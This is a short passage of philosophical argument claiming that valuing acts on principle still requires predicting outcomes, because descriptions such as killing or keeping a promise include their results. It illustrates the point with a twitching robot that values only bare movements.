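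Someone who values actions on principle could reply that the act itself is sometimes the reason for choosing it. A person may keep a promise because it is a promise, whatever follows. This is a good reply to the charge of hiding reasons, but it doesn't remove outcomes entirely, because many descriptions of acts include results. Pulling a trigger is killing only if somebody dies, and posting a cheque keeps a promise to pay only if the cheque is good. Unless an agent values bare movements, as the twitching robot does, it has to predict some results of its movements to know which act it would be performing.
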